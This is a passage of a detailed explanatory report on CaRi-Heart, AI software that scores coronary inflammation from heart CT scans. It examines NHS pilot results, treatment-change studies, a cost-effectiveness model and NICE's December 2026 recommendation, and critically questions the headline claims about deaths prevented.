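Cardiologists at Jersey General Hospital repeated the exercise with 164 patients whose health insurance covered the test. *Coronary inflammation and AI-Risk scores from cardiovascular computed tomography* (Henry, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that each patient's usual cardiologist made a plan, then reconsidered it after receiving the CaRi-Heart results at least 48 hours later. An independent clinician recorded any change. The study was more independent than the NHS one, although its authors' affiliations include the Oxford division where Caristo's founders work.

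Doctors changed the plan for 54 patients (33%). Of these, 31 started a statin and 23 had their dose increased. Changes were about as common in people with no CAD (32%) as in those with non-obstructive CAD (37%), but doctors changed the plan for only 2 of the 17 people with possible obstructive CAD. That group is already treated intensively, so there is less to change after seeing the report.

In the Jersey results, as in ORFAN, patients were placed in the higher of the two risk classes given by their AI-Risk percentage and their inflammation percentiles. A patient is in the very high class if AI-Risk is 10% or more, or if the inflammation score for the right coronary or left anterior descending artery is above the 90th percentile. The 58-year-old man in the earlier example, with an AI-Risk of 6% and one artery at the 92nd percentile, would therefore be at very high risk.

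Of the 164 patients in Jersey, 79 were in the high or very high class, but only 22 had an AI-Risk above 5%. Most of the 79 were therefore classified that way because of their percentile rather than a substantial predicted risk of death. At least 32 of the 54 treatment changes were in people with an AI-Risk of 5% or less. Treating them may still be sensible, because inflammation could harm them over decades, but few of them would be likely to die of heart disease within eight years, with or without a statin.

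### The NHS England pilot

NHS England then paid for a pilot of CaRi-Heart in rapid access chest pain clinics. A Caristo press release published by NS Medical Devices lists five trusts: the four from the earlier study and Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital. CaRi-Heart analysed the scans of clinic patients who had a CTCA under NICE's guideline.

The clinics used a treatment algorithm that links the results to suggested drugs. At Milton Keynes, the suggestions followed European guidelines based on SCORE, a calculator that estimates the risk of cardiovascular death. Doctors there could choose from statins, ezetimibe, aspirin and colchicine.

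The most detailed published results come from Milton Keynes. *Impact of the AI-based CariHeart risk score, using cardiac CT angiography* (Sanfeliu Garces, Barnfather and colleagues, 2025) gives interim figures for 114 people with no narrowing of 50% or more. AI-Risk was above 5% in 63 of them (55%). A high inflammation score, found in 94 (82%), meant one above the 75th percentile in the right coronary or left anterior descending artery, or above the 90th in the left circumflex.

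The 82% figure is implausibly high if the percentiles fit these patients. In the reference group, 25% of people are above the threshold in each of the first two arteries and 10% in the third. The total would be 60% if nobody had a high score in more than one artery, and it should be well below that because scores in the three arteries tend to rise together. Either people at this clinic had much more inflammation than the patients in Cleveland and Erlangen, or the software did not fully correct for differences between scanners. In the second case, doctors would have been treating some people because the hospital's scanner raised their scores.

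The full results came out on 6 November 2026, less than four weeks before NICE's recommendation. *Computed Tomography Angiography-Derived Pericoronary Fat Attenuation Index and AI-Based Cardiovascular Risk Score* (Sanfeliu Garces, Alsinbili and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 patients who attended between January and September 2024. For 133 of them, it compares the treatment recommended based on the ordinary assessment with the treatment recommended once a cardiologist also had the CaRi-Heart report.

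| Treatment to start or increase | Without CaRi-Heart | With CaRi-Heart |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 40 (30%) | 112 (84%) |
| Statin | 31 (23%) | 86 (65%) |
| Ezetimibe | 11 (8%) | 75 (56%) |
| Aspirin or a similar drug | 10 (8%) | 36 (27%) |
| Colchicine | 6 (5%) | 20 (15%) |

The 84% is not directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier study, because it includes treatment that patients would have been offered without the report. The 45% counts only changes made after doctors saw the report. For statins alone, the report added about 41 percentage points at Milton Keynes, close to the 37% of patients whose statin treatment changed in the earlier study. The two studies differed more on ezetimibe and aspirin. Sanfeliu Garces and colleagues warn that aspirin has a limited role in people who have never had a heart attack or stroke, and say they had no cholesterol results to show who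 needed ezetimibe.

The doctors did not recommend reducing anyone's treatment, with or without the report. They also did not record whether patients took the drugs, had side effects or had fewer heart attacks.

The latest figure for the whole pilot comes from the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, which announced on 2 December 2026 that around half of more than 1,600 participants had started a statin or increased their dose after CaRi-Heart reclassified their risk. This is stronger evidence than a count of changed plans because it is based on prescriptions. But the announcement gives no comparison with similar patients who did not have the test, and at Milton Keynes almost a quarter of patients would have started a statin or increased their dose without the test.

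### Could doctors offer the statins without the test?

In December 2023, after the study of 744 patients had ended, NICE updated its guideline on cardiovascular risk. Doctors should no longer rule out atorvastatin 20 mg, a standard preventive dose, just because a person's QRISK3 score is below 10%. They can prescribe it if the person makes an informed choice to take it, or if there is concern that the score underestimates the risk. The second condition could easily apply to someone with chest pain and plaque on a scan.

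The same guideline encourages more treatment for people who already have cardiovascular disease. Doctors can consider adding ezetimibe to the highest statin dose a patient tolerates, even if their cholesterol is already on target.

NICE repeated in 2025 that wider use of these drugs could reduce the effect of CaRi-Heart. About 5.3 million people in England received a statin or ezetimibe from their GP in 2023 to 2024, almost 900,000 more than the year before.

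There are three pieces of evidence on how many of the changes depend on the test, and they point in different directions.

The Jersey results support the objection. Of the 54 people whose treatment changed, 29 had a QRISK3 score of 10% or more, so NICE's guideline would already have supported offering them a statin. Some were already taking one and had the dose increased. For the others, the report mainly prompted treatment they could have had without it.

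Tsiachristas and colleagues tried to answer this objection in a second study, of 1,214 patients at four NHS hospitals, by comparing CaRi-Heart with a hypothetical doctor who follows NICE's guidelines perfectly. They calculated that the test would still lead to new or stronger treatment for 39% of patients. However, they used the guideline from before the December 2023 update. The figure also depends on CaRi-Heart's own rule for who needs treatment. If the patients resembled the reference group, at least a quarter of them would be in the high or very high class because of their percentile, whatever their risk of death.

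The Milton Keynes patients attended after the guideline update, but doctors still recommended starting or increasing a statin for far more patients with the report (65%) than without it (23%). The clinic was evidently not treating everyone the more permissive guideline allowed. Sanfeliu Garces and colleagues did not systematically record QRISK3 scores, so it is unclear how many of the additional patients already qualified. Many probably did, because people with an AI-Risk above 5% were 66 on average and 60% of them had high blood pressure.

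The Milton Keynes results are also the best argument for doing without the test. The CaRi-Heart reports recommended a statin for 123 of the 133 patients (92.5%) and aspirin for 108 (81%), and the recommendations did not differ significantly between people at high and lower risk. The test therefore did little to select patients for statins, and the clinic could have reached almost the same people by offering a statin to everyone after the scan, without paying for software.

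### From a prescription to a prevented heart attack

The gain from each additional prescription is small, even when the drug works well. Suppose 1,000 people have the test and 240 of them start a statin, the same share as in the first NHS study. If 6% of those 240 (about 14 people) would otherwise have a heart attack within eight years, and the statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks, then three or four people avoid one. If half of the 240 soon stop taking the tablets, the number falls to about two.

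None of the CaRi-Heart studies has reported how many patients kept taking their tablets. *Cost-effectiveness Analysis of Anatomic vs Functional Index Testing*, a US modelling study, illustrates how heart scans in general can lose some of their benefit when patients stop taking statins. It compared CTCA with tests of blood flow to the heart and assumed that everyone in the CTCA group stopped taking statins after five years. CTCA kept a small advantage, with 52.5% of its group having a major cardiac event over their lifetimes, compared with 53.3% of the other group.

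Supporters of CaRi-Heart can reply that a personal result makes patients more likely to accept a statin and keep taking it. The report describes the patient's own arteries, whereas a GP's estimate that 8 in 100 people like them will have a heart attack or stroke describes a group. NICE's experts thought clearer information might motivate some people to take medicines and change their habits. NICE added that better adherence could reduce health inequalities, because some groups are less likely to take preventive drugs.

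The best evidence that information from a heart scan can save lives comes from SCOT-HEART, the Scottish trial of CTCA. It randomly assigned people with chest pain to standard care with or without the scan. After five years, 2.3% of those assigned to the scan had died of coronary disease or had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 3.9% of the others. The benefit probably came from better diagnosis and more preventive treatment. But everyone eligible for CaRi-Heart has already had a CTCA, so standard care already includes that benefit. None of the studies of CaRi-Heart has measured whether a second report on the same scan adds to it.

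A personal result can also do harm. It may make people anxious, and NICE's experts said some may worry that a recorded risk will affect their job, professional certification or insurance. Others may ask for repeat scans to see whether the inflammation has gone down, which would expose them to more radiation and increase demand for scanners.

### Colchicine and other drugs that target inflammation

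If CaRi-Heart identifies inflammation, treating it directly seems natural. Statins do not always remove it. *Targeting Inflammation Across the Myocardial Infarction Continuum*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of people who took statins and had received a stent. A month later, more than 40% still had raised C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation.

Colchicine is an old, cheap drug for gout. Two large trials of it in heart patients reached different results:

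| | LoDoCo2 (2020) | CLEAR SYNERGY (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,522 with stable coronary disease | 7,062 who had just had a heart attack |
| Major cardiovascular events with colchicine | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| Major cardiovascular events with placebo | 9.6% | 9.3% |

The drug reduced events by almost a third in the first trial and made no clear difference in the second. This may be because it helps stable patients more than those who have just had a heart attack. Even LoDoCo2 did not show that the drug reduces deaths. Both trials enrolled people with established heart disease, which most people who have a CTCA for chest pain do not have.

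Colchicine is still not licensed in the UK for preventing heart disease, as Sanfeliu Garces and colleagues noted in November 2026. Doctors can prescribe it outside its licence, and at Milton Keynes the CaRi-Heart report led doctors to recommend it for 20 patients instead of 6.

Neither colchicine trial used FAI to choose patients. The CANTOS trial did choose patients by inflammation, using a blood test for C-reactive protein. It gave heart attack survivors with raised levels canakinumab, an antibody that blocks an inflammatory signal, and the drug reduced further cardiovascular events. A similar trial for CaRi-Heart would recruit people with a high FAI-Score and randomly assign them to an anti-inflammatory drug or a placebo.

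Researchers have come closer to this with orticumab, an experimental antibody against a damaged form of cholesterol particle. Farina, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Inhibition of oxidized low-density lipoprotein with orticumab inhibits coronary inflammation*, reported that it reduced coronary inflammation in a small randomised trial, but the participants had psoriasis, an inflammatory skin disease. Cheerag Shirodaria of Caristo and Charalambos Antoniades were co-authors. The trial suggests that a drug can lower the reading, but this helps patients only if they also have fewer heart attacks.

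### No study has yet compared heart attacks with and without the test

In its November 2025 review, NICE found no direct evidence that using CaRi-Heart changes patients' health. The Jersey study and the 2026 Milton Keynes paper report only treatment decisions, and both include the caveat that their results are not direct evidence of a change in patients' health. The case that CaRi-Heart reduces heart attacks and deaths therefore rests on the linked evidence that Tsiachristas and colleagues put together.

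The closest thing to direct evidence that patients benefit is still CRISP-CT, which suggested that a statin or aspirin might remove the extra risk. *The Perivascular Fat Attenuation Index*, a review, also describes this result as a sign that treatment may help. Tsiachristas and colleagues cite research in which statins reduced coronary inflammation. Both findings make a benefit plausible, but the CRISP-CT estimates were too imprecise to show one.

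NICE's March 2026 scope lists two studies under way in the United States:

| | CARE-CCTA | SMART-CCTA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | About 15,000 people | About 300 people |
| Setting | Community-based | Several centres |
| Main question | Does CaRi-Heart change treatment decisions and referrals? | Does CaRi-Heart change doctors' recommendations? |
| Expected completion | January 2028 | Not given |

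SMART-CCTA-1 closely resembles the study of 744 NHS patients. Its doctors record a recommendation based on the CTCA and clinical details, then see the CaRi-Heart analysis and record any change. CARE-CCTA is about 20 times as large as the NHS study, so it could show much more precisely which patients' treatment changes. But as NICE describes them, both studies compare decisions, not heart attacks or deaths. American doctors also use different guidelines and risk calculators, so NHS doctors may change a different share of treatment plans.

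## The cost model and the estimate of deaths prevented, 2025

The claim that CaRi-Heart could prevent one in eight cardiac deaths comes from a computer model, because no trial has counted the deaths it prevents. The model, built by Tsiachristas and colleagues, combines the death rates in ORFAN, the treatment changes in the survey of 744 NHS patients and the effects of statins in earlier trials. Their paper appeared online in September 2024 and in the 2025 volume of *European Heart Journal – Quality of Care and Clinical Outcomes*.

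The published model covers a lifetime and takes account of the scan results, unlike the version the Oxford economists were building during NICE's first review. The published model still puts people with clean arteries in the same group as people with mild plaque.

### Thirty years in steps of three months

The model simulates the same patients twice, once with standard care and once with CaRi-Heart added. It starts with a decision tree that sorts patients into six groups by AI-Risk class and whether they have obstructive CAD. In each group, some people start a statin because of the report, some increase their dose, and the rest carry on as they would have without it.

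The patients then enter a Markov model with seven health states: no obstructive CAD, obstructive CAD, heart attack, ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked artery), heart failure, cardiac death and death from another cause. Every three months, each patient stays in the same state or moves to another, and the model adds up costs and QALYs. It stops after 30 years, which the researchers treat as a lifetime.

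The model covers NHS and social care costs. It discounts costs and QALYs at 3.5% a year, so a QALY gained in ten years' time counts as 0.71.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| How often patients have a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, or die of heart disease | 3,393 ORFAN patients, who had 706 MACE |
| How many people start a statin or increase their dose because of the report | The survey of 744 patients |
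| The same, if doctors already followed NICE's guidelines perfectly | The study of 1,214 patients |
| How much statins reduce the risk | A meta-analysis of randomised trials |

To estimate the chance of each event in a three-month step, the researchers divided the number of events by the total months of patient follow-up, then multiplied by three. ORFAN had 339 cardiac deaths in roughly 313,000 months, an average chance of about 0.3% per step.

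NICE identifies the meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, as the 2012 analysis by the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaborators. They compared the effects of statins in people at five levels of risk. Tsiachristas and colleagues describe the meta-analysis as covering 170,000 people in 26 trials, although the 2012 analysis included 27 trials.

In the model, patients begin with an LDL ("bad") cholesterol of 3.7 mmol/L. Starting atorvastatin at 40 mg lowers this by 48%, or 1.78 mmol/L. Going from 40 to 80 mg lowers it by only another 0.19 mmol/L. If each reduction of 1 mmol/L prevents about a fifth of events, as the trials suggest, then starting the drug prevents about a third of them and doubling the dose about 4%. Almost all the benefit in the model must therefore come from the 24% of patients who start a statin because of the CaRi-Heart report.

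These figures also allow a rough check of the headline result of 12%. If the 24% had only average risk, treating them would prevent about 8% of cardiac deaths. For treatment to prevent 12%, they would have to account for about a third of the deaths that would otherwise happen, which is plausible for a test that picks out people at higher risk.

### One death prevented for every 39 scans

Tsiachristas and colleagues report results for 5,000 simulated patients. Dividing each number of prevented events by its percentage reduction gives the approximate number of events without the test.

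| Event | Prevented per 5,000 people | Reduction | Approximate total without the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac death | 129 | 12% | 1,075 |
| Heart attack | 96 | 11% | 870 |
| Heart failure | 68 | 4% | 1,700 |
| Stroke | 22 | 4% | 550 |

Without the test, about one in five patients in the model would die of heart disease within 30 years. Hospitals would have to analyse about 39 scans to prevent one of these deaths, which would cost about £27,000 at £700 per analysis.

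The average patient gains 0.21 QALYs, equivalent to about 11 weeks in full health. The researchers calculated the ICER at three prices:

| Price per scan | Extra cost per patient | ICER |
|---|---|---|
| £300 | £293 | £1,371 |
| £500 | £493 | £2,307 |
| £700 | £693 | £3,244 |

At £500, the ICER is £493 divided by 0.21, or about £2,350. The published figure is slightly lower because the gain before rounding was closer to 0.214. All three results are far below NICE's threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

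In the model, the test raises NHS spending by £7 less than its price, whatever that price is. The increase is almost the full price because, over 30 years, the savings from prevented illness only just exceed the other extra costs, such as the drugs. By contrast, Silverwood (2024), in *Study argues CaRi heart technology cuts cardiac deaths by 12%*, reported that the system could "significantly cut down on costs".

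The average of 13.88 QALYs for patients on standard care is hard to explain. With a discount of 3.5% a year, even 30 years in perfect health come to only about 19 QALYs. Almost 30% of the ORFAN patients whose data the model uses died during a median follow-up of 7.7 years. If all the others had lived out the 30 years in perfect health, the average would still have been only about 14. Perhaps the researchers used lower death rates from non-cardiac causes than ORFAN recorded, or the published totals leave out the discount. If simulated patients live longer than real ones, each prevented cardiac death adds too many QALYs, and the gain of 0.21 is too high.

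### How wrong could the model be?

The researchers also changed one assumption at a time, with the price fixed at £700:

| Scenario | QALYs gained | ICER |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.21 | £3,244 |
| Doctors already follow NICE's guidelines perfectly | 0.22 | £3,103 |
| Very-high-risk patients also take colchicine | 0.39 | £1,837 |
| Only people without obstructive CAD have the test | 0.24 | £2,898 |
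| Statins work half as well | 0.11 | £6,592 |
| The report changes half as many people's risk class | 0.11 | £6,522 |

The paper gives the ICER for the last scenario as £5,522 in the text and £6,522 in the table. The table must be right, because halving the QALYs gained roughly doubles the ICER.

The colchicine result is the least secure. The researchers assumed that the drug prevents a further 20% of MACE in all very-high-risk patients whose statin treatment changed. MACE in their model include cardiac deaths. They took the 20% figure from LoDoCo2, the more favourable of the two large colchicine trials, but even LoDoCo2 did not show fewer deaths.

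The scenario with perfect guideline care is also a weaker check than it sounds, because patients on standard care have the same costs and QALYs as in the main analysis, although better care should make them healthier. The scenario seems to change only how many extra people doctors treat because of CaRi-Heart.

Even so, the ICER leaves a lot of room for error. If statins worked half as well and the report changed half as many patients' risk classes, the ICER would be about £13,000 per QALY. At £700 per scan, it would stay below £20,000 per QALY as long as the test delivered at least about a sixth of the predicted benefit.

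Tsiachristas and colleagues also ran the model 1,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and every ICER was well below £20,000. These runs account for errors in the inputs but not in the reasoning that connects them. None includes the possibility that treating people on the basis of the report prevents no deaths or illness, in which case the NHS would pay £700 per patient for no benefit.

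### Where the figure of 7,740 deaths a year comes from

Publicity for the model began in October 2024, when Silverwood reported that CaRi-Heart could reduce cardiac deaths across the NHS by 12%. The model covers only people who have a CTCA, and on 2 December 2026 the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre described the result more accurately, as a 12% reduction in cardiac deaths "in people given a CCTA scan".

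The next day, Faisal made a much larger claim, writing that the modelling suggested the test would prevent around 7,740 cardiac deaths in England every year. In Greece, bankingnews.gr's *Συγκλονιστική ανακάλυψη από Έλληνα!* (2026) gave the figure as more than 7,700 a year. It is unclear who first published the annual figure, which does not appear in the main text of Tsiachristas and colleagues' paper.

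England does about 300,000 of these scans a year, which is 60 groups of 5,000, and 60 times 129 is 7,740.

But the 129 deaths are spread over 30 years, so the 7,740 is the number of cardiac deaths prevented over the remaining lives of the people scanned in one year, an average of 258 a year. If the NHS tested 300,000 people every year, the annual number would rise towards 7,740 over about three decades, as the number of living people who had been tested grew. A cardiac death counts as "prevented" if the person instead dies of something else or is still alive when the model stops.

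Reading 7,740 as an annual figure seems more credible than it is because the number happens to be 12% of the about 63,000 people in the UK who die of coronary artery disease each year. Most of those people will not have had a CTCA that year, and the test cannot help people who never have the scan.

SCOT-HEART gives a sense of how large the predicted benefit is. The University of Edinburgh's *Routine scans prevent thousands of heart attacks* (2024) reports that, after ten years, 90 people assigned to the scan had had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 124 in the other group. More than 4,100 people took part, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Starting routine scans prevented thousands of heart attacks*, so the scan prevented about 16 non-fatal heart attacks per 1,000 people. The model predicts that adding CaRi-Heart would prevent another 19 heart attacks per 1,000 over 30 years.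 By that estimate, rereading the scan with software would prevent about as many heart attacks in 30 years as the scan itself did in ten. The longer period makes this possible, but it is a large benefit to expect from a second analysis of the same scan.

### The assumptions behind the 12%

The model assumes that statins work as well in people grouped by AI-Risk as in people grouped by conventional risk, which NICE considers uncertain. The researchers applied trial results from groups defined by conventional risk to groups defined by CaRi-Heart. The trial analysis grouped people by their five-year risk of any major vascular event, including non-fatal heart attacks and strokes, whereas CaRi-Heart's classes depend on the risk of cardiac death and the inflammation percentiles.

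The mismatch may not matter much, because statins in the trials reduced events by a similar proportion at every level of risk. But their effect in people with inflamed arteries could be larger or smaller than the model assumes.

The main analysis assumes that patients take their statins as prescribed for 30 years. Tsiachristas and colleagues suggest poor adherence as one reason statins might work half as well, but call that scenario "highly pessimistic". That scenario would be about right if half the patients soon stopped taking the drug. The test would then prevent about 65 cardiac deaths per 5,000 people, and the estimate of 7,740 would fall to about 3,900.

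**The model assumes that nobody's treatment changes later.** The researchers acknowledge this. The assumption probably exaggerates the benefit. A man of 58 whose doctor does not offer him a statin after the scan may well qualify for one at 63, because QRISK3 scores rise with age. For him, the test would bring treatment forward by five years, but in the model it adds 30 years of treatment.

**The model assumes that standard care has not changed.** The survey and the ORFAN scans both date from before NICE's guideline update of December 2023, and NICE warned that the ICER could rise because more people now take a statin or ezetimibe. If half of those who started a statin because of the CaRi-Heart report would now get one anyway, the ICER would be close to the £6,522 scenario. In Milton Keynes, the CaRi-Heart report still led to many more statin recommendations in 2024, which suggests that the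 change has been smaller so far.

**People who get the test are as ill as the ORFAN patients.** About 1.3% of those patients died of heart disease each year. In the scan group of SCOT-HEART, fewer than 0.5% a year died of coronary disease or had a non-fatal heart attack. The definitions differ, because cardiac deaths in ORFAN include those from heart failure and abnormal heart rhythms. But unlike ORFAN, SCOT-HEART recruited only people with chest pain.

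If chest pain patients die of heart disease at a third of the ORFAN rate, a 12% reduction would prevent about 43 deaths per 5,000 people. Hospitals would then have to analyse about 116 scans to prevent one death, and the ICER at £700 would be roughly £10,000. However, the model underestimates the value of preventing a first heart attack, because the researchers assumed that it does not make a second more likely, when in reality it does.

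Most of these assumptions probably overstate the benefit. Any one of them could be wrong without pushing the ICER above £20,000, but the number of deaths prevented is directly proportional to the benefit. The conclusion that the test is good value at these prices is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 7,740 or the claim of one in eight.

### Why a cheap ICER can still mean a large bill

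The ICER compares cost with benefit for an average patient, so it is the same whether the NHS tests 100 people or 300,000. The total cost, however, rises with the number of scans. Analysing all 300,000 would cost £210 million a year at £700 per scan, and still £90 million at £300.

Tsiachristas and colleagues estimated the cost of a gradual introduction at £700 per scan. NICE's 2025 review gives their figures:

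| Year | Share of scans analysed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | £2.8 million |
| 2 | 5% | £7.1 million |
| 3 | 10% | £14.2 million |
| 4 | 15% | £22.0 million |
| 5 | 20% | £30.2 million |

The total estimated cost is £76.2 million over five years. The estimates are low partly because only one in five patients would have the test even in the fifth year. They also imply only about 200,000 to 215,000 scans a year. With 300,000 scans, the fifth year would cost £42 million.

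The NHS would pay for each analysis at the time of the scan, but patients would gain their extra QALYs over the next 30 years. The £76.2 million would pay for about 109,000 tests, which on the model's assumptions would eventually prevent about 2,800 cardiac deaths. Perhaps 100 to 200 of those would be in the fifth year. A hospital that has to balance its budget that year would bear most of the cost and get very little of the benefit. It could not recover the money later, because in the model the test never saves as much as it costs.

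## The 2026 reassessment and the December recommendation

On 13 November 2025 NICE announced that it would update its guidance on CaRi-Heart, because new evidence could change the 2023 decision to restrict the test to research. In December 2026 it recommended the test for the NHS.

### The evidence that reopened the case

Caristo had submitted the new research that NICE listed in its review: the ORFAN paper by Chan and colleagues, the cost model by Tsiachristas and colleagues, the survey of treatment decisions in four NHS trusts, and an unpublished abstract on how well AI-Risk works in different demographic groups. Chan was the first author of the ORFAN paper and the abstract, and a co-author of the cost model.

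NICE cited no study of coronary fat by researchers without ties to Caristo. It omitted, for example, the Finnish study in which ordinary fat attenuation did not predict heart attacks or deaths. These omissions matter less at the review stage than they would in the full assessment, because at review NICE only had to decide whether the recommendation might change.

The review also misdescribes the 2021 study. NICE lists the "Duke Activity Status Index", a questionnaire about how much physical effort a person can manage, among the risk factors in the study's comparison model. The researchers actually used the modified Duke index, which grades the narrowings on the scan. The distinction is important because the committee's main complaint in 2023 was that the comparison left out what doctors can see on the scan. However, the mistake probably made no difference, because ORFAN had since provided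 a fairer comparison.

### The question NICE asked

In March 2026 NICE published the scope of the assessment. The committee had to decide whether offering CaRi-Heart to adults with suspected CAD is "a clinically and cost-effective use of NHS resources". The answer depends heavily on what the test is compared with.

NICE chose current NHS practice as the comparison, in which a doctor reads the CTCA and considers the patient's history and risk factors. In 2023 the committee had wanted researchers to use QRISK3 as the comparison for people with no CAD on the scan. The scope mentions conventional risk factors and clinical judgement but does not require a calculated risk score. Comparing the test with current practice is realistic, and it also favours CaRi-Heart. If a clinic sends home a man with a QRISK3 score of 12% and no statin, and the CaRi-Heart report leads to a statin, the prescription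 is attributed to the test even though NICE's guideline already supported it.

Under the scope, the committee compares CaRi-Heart only with current practice. The scope leaves out other options, such as offering a statin to everyone after the scan, or making sure that every CTCA report describes plaque and calcium and recommends treatment. To illustrate the problem with invented figures, suppose that, among 1,000 people, current practice prevents 10 deaths, a better standard report prevents 14 and CaRi-Heart prevents 15. If the 1,000 CaRi-Heart tests cost £500,000, each extra death prevented costs £100,000 compared with current practice. Compared with the better report, it costs almost £500,000, assuming that the report is cheap.

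NICE also listed the outcomes it wanted evidence on, such as the accuracy of the predictions and changes in treatment. The main CaRi-Heart studies had not measured some of these, including whether patients took their tablets, how anxious the result made them and how many had side effects from a statin. NICE defined MACE as cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal strokes, whereas ORFAN counted cardiac deaths, heart attacks and new heart failure.

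NICE proposed a routine-use assessment partly because the amount of evidence had grown and because CaRi-Heart is "potentially transformative or disruptive" under a government classification of medical technology. That label reflects the software's intended purpose, extending CTCA from finding narrowed arteries to assessing inflammation, and not whether it succeeds. NICE stated that its description of the product relied on Caristo, experts and public information, and that it had not independently evaluated it.

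The assessment covered only CaRi-Heart, so a hospital cannot use the recommendation to justify using other software to measure the fat around the arteries.

### From the scope to the final guidance

NICE appointed Coreva Scientific as the external assessment group (EAG), replacing the team from 2022. The old team would have been reviewing a model by one of its own members, because Apostolos Tsiachristas had co-written the earlier EAG report and then led the published cost model.

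| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | NICE selects the topic |
| 13 November 2025 | NICE publishes its decision to update the guidance |
| 9 December 2025 | Work on the scope begins |
| 17 February 2026 | Workshop on the scope |
| 3 March 2026 | NICE launches the assessment |
| 12 August 2026 | First committee meeting (provisional date) |
| 15 September to 5 October 2026 | Consultation on the draft (provisional dates) |
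| 14 October 2026 | Second committee meeting (provisional date) |
| 5 November 2026 | Resolution, the stage for objections (provisional date) |
| 2 December 2026 | NICE publishes the guidance |

In June 2026 NICE still described the later dates as provisional. It published the guidance on the planned day, which suggests, but does not confirm, that it also held the meetings and consultation on schedule.

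If NICE kept to the schedule, two of the most recent studies were published after the second committee meeting. The full Milton Keynes results appeared on 6 November and the *JAMA Cardiology* study of 19,110 patients on 11 November. The committee may still have seen the results, because NICE accepts unpublished data in confidence, as it did with the abstract on demographic groups. But doctors and researchers who commented on the draft could not have read either paper in its published form.

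### What NICE recommended

The guidance recommends that CaRi-Heart be available to everyone who has a heart CT scan after chest pain, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre. The centre backed the research, and NICE's own wording may be narrower or add conditions.

In practice, not everyone can have the test, because the software is authorised only for people aged 30 to 80 and cannot analyse every scan. The figure of about 300,000 scans a year covers all CTCAs in England, so the number done for chest pain may be somewhat lower.

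The scope had allowed the committee to consider people with no CAD, non-obstructive CAD and obstructive CAD separately. If the Oxford description is right, the committee chose not to limit the test to the first two groups. A limit would have made some sense. In Jersey, doctors changed the treatment of only 2 of 17 people with possible obstructive CAD, because such patients already get intensive treatment. At 19% of scans, people with obstructive CAD would account for about 57,000 tests a year, which would cost about £28 million at Caristo's private price of £495 each.

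However, in the published model, testing everyone was only slightly worse value than limiting the test to people without obstructive CAD. Testing everyone is also simpler, because the hospital can send every scan to Caristo without waiting for a specialist to grade any narrowing.

Readers need the guidance itself, rather than announcements, to establish the price the NHS will pay, the ICER the committee accepted and any data that hospitals must collect. Caristo's £495 price dates from 2023, and the prices in the published model are assumptions. The committee presumably accepted an ICER of no more than £30,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's range.

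### Reactions to the decision

The British Heart Foundation, the University of Oxford and Caristo Diagnostics all welcomed the recommendation. The foundation, which had helped fund the research, announced that the test had been "approved for NHS use". The Oxford centre also used the word "approved" and said that the test's potential to save lives could now be realised. Caristo titled its press release *Caristo Wins NICE Backing to Uncover Hidden Heart Risk Across the UK* (2026).

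NICE decided that CaRi-Heart was worth using in the NHS. Calling the test "approved" could mislead, because NICE does not license devices and CaRi-Heart already had the UKCA and CE marks it needed to be sold. The recommendation does not put the software into any hospital, although the trade publication ICT&health titled its article *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026).

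All three organisations have a financial or scientific interest in the test's success. The most detailed criticism is still in NICE's own review and scope, which noted that there was no direct evidence on patients' health, that statins were more widely used and that there were no established guidelines for acting on the results.

### The four research questions of 2023

By December 2026 the published evidence had improved on all four of the questions NICE asked in 2023, but by very different amounts.

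| Question in 2023 | Evidence published since then | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does testing improve patients' health? | A model that links separate studies | A count of heart attacks or deaths with and without the test |
| Do the results change doctors' decisions? | The survey in four trusts, the Jersey study and the NHS pilot | A control group of doctors who review their plans without the report |
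| What does it cost the NHS? | A model with three possible prices and a five-year budget | Costs measured in hospitals that use the test |
| How well does it predict risk in the UK? | ORFAN, including people with little or no narrowing | Published results for ethnic groups, and a test by an independent team |

ORFAN provided the strongest evidence, because it tested a fixed version of the score on NHS patients. The evidence that doctors prescribe more after reading the report is also fairly convincing.

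The evidence is weakest on the first question. In 2023 NICE was willing to accept linked evidence, but the committee also wanted a study showing that treating people with high and low coronary inflammation reduces cardiac events or deaths. No published study of CaRi-Heart has shown this. The committee must therefore have relaxed that requirement or relied on unpublished evidence.

There is a reasonable case for relaxing it for statins, which seem to work about equally well at every level of risk. The case is much weaker for colchicine, because the reason to prescribe it for a high FAI-Score is the inflammation itself.

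### Can the NHS still find out whether the test saves lives?

A recommendation for routine use sets no deadline for collecting the missing data on heart attacks and deaths, so the data may never be collected. A conditional recommendation for early use would have set one. NICE has used early-use guidance for AI-assisted echocardiography, which analyses ultrasound scans to help diagnose and monitor heart failure.

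A gradual roll-out would let NHS England choose at random which hospitals start first, then use national records to compare their patients with those at hospitals still waiting. If the comparison counted heart attacks as well as deaths, it could take less than the five to ten years that Caristo had estimated for a trial of deaths alone.

Suppose 60,000 people have the test, a fifth of one year's scans, and 60,000 similar people do not. In the untested group, about 900 people (1.5%) might have a heart attack or die of heart disease within three years. If the test reduces this by 12%, as the published model predicts for cardiac deaths, the number in the tested group would be 108 lower. Chance could easily produce a difference of about 80, so a real difference of 108 would probably be detectable. Differences between hospitals would make it harder to detect, and the NHS might need more patients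 or a longer study. But once every hospital uses the test, there will be no untested group for comparison.

### Does the NHS have to pay for it?

The legal force of a NICE recommendation depends on the programme that produced it. When NICE recommends a medicine in a technology appraisal, the NHS in England normally has to make funding available within three months. NICE's guidance on tests and devices has traditionally carried no such deadline.

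CaRi-Heart went through the HealthTech programme. The scope does not mention a funding requirement. It lists the test's cost as a possible barrier to adoption and suggests that commissioners, who plan and pay for local services, may need to consider the effect on their budgets.

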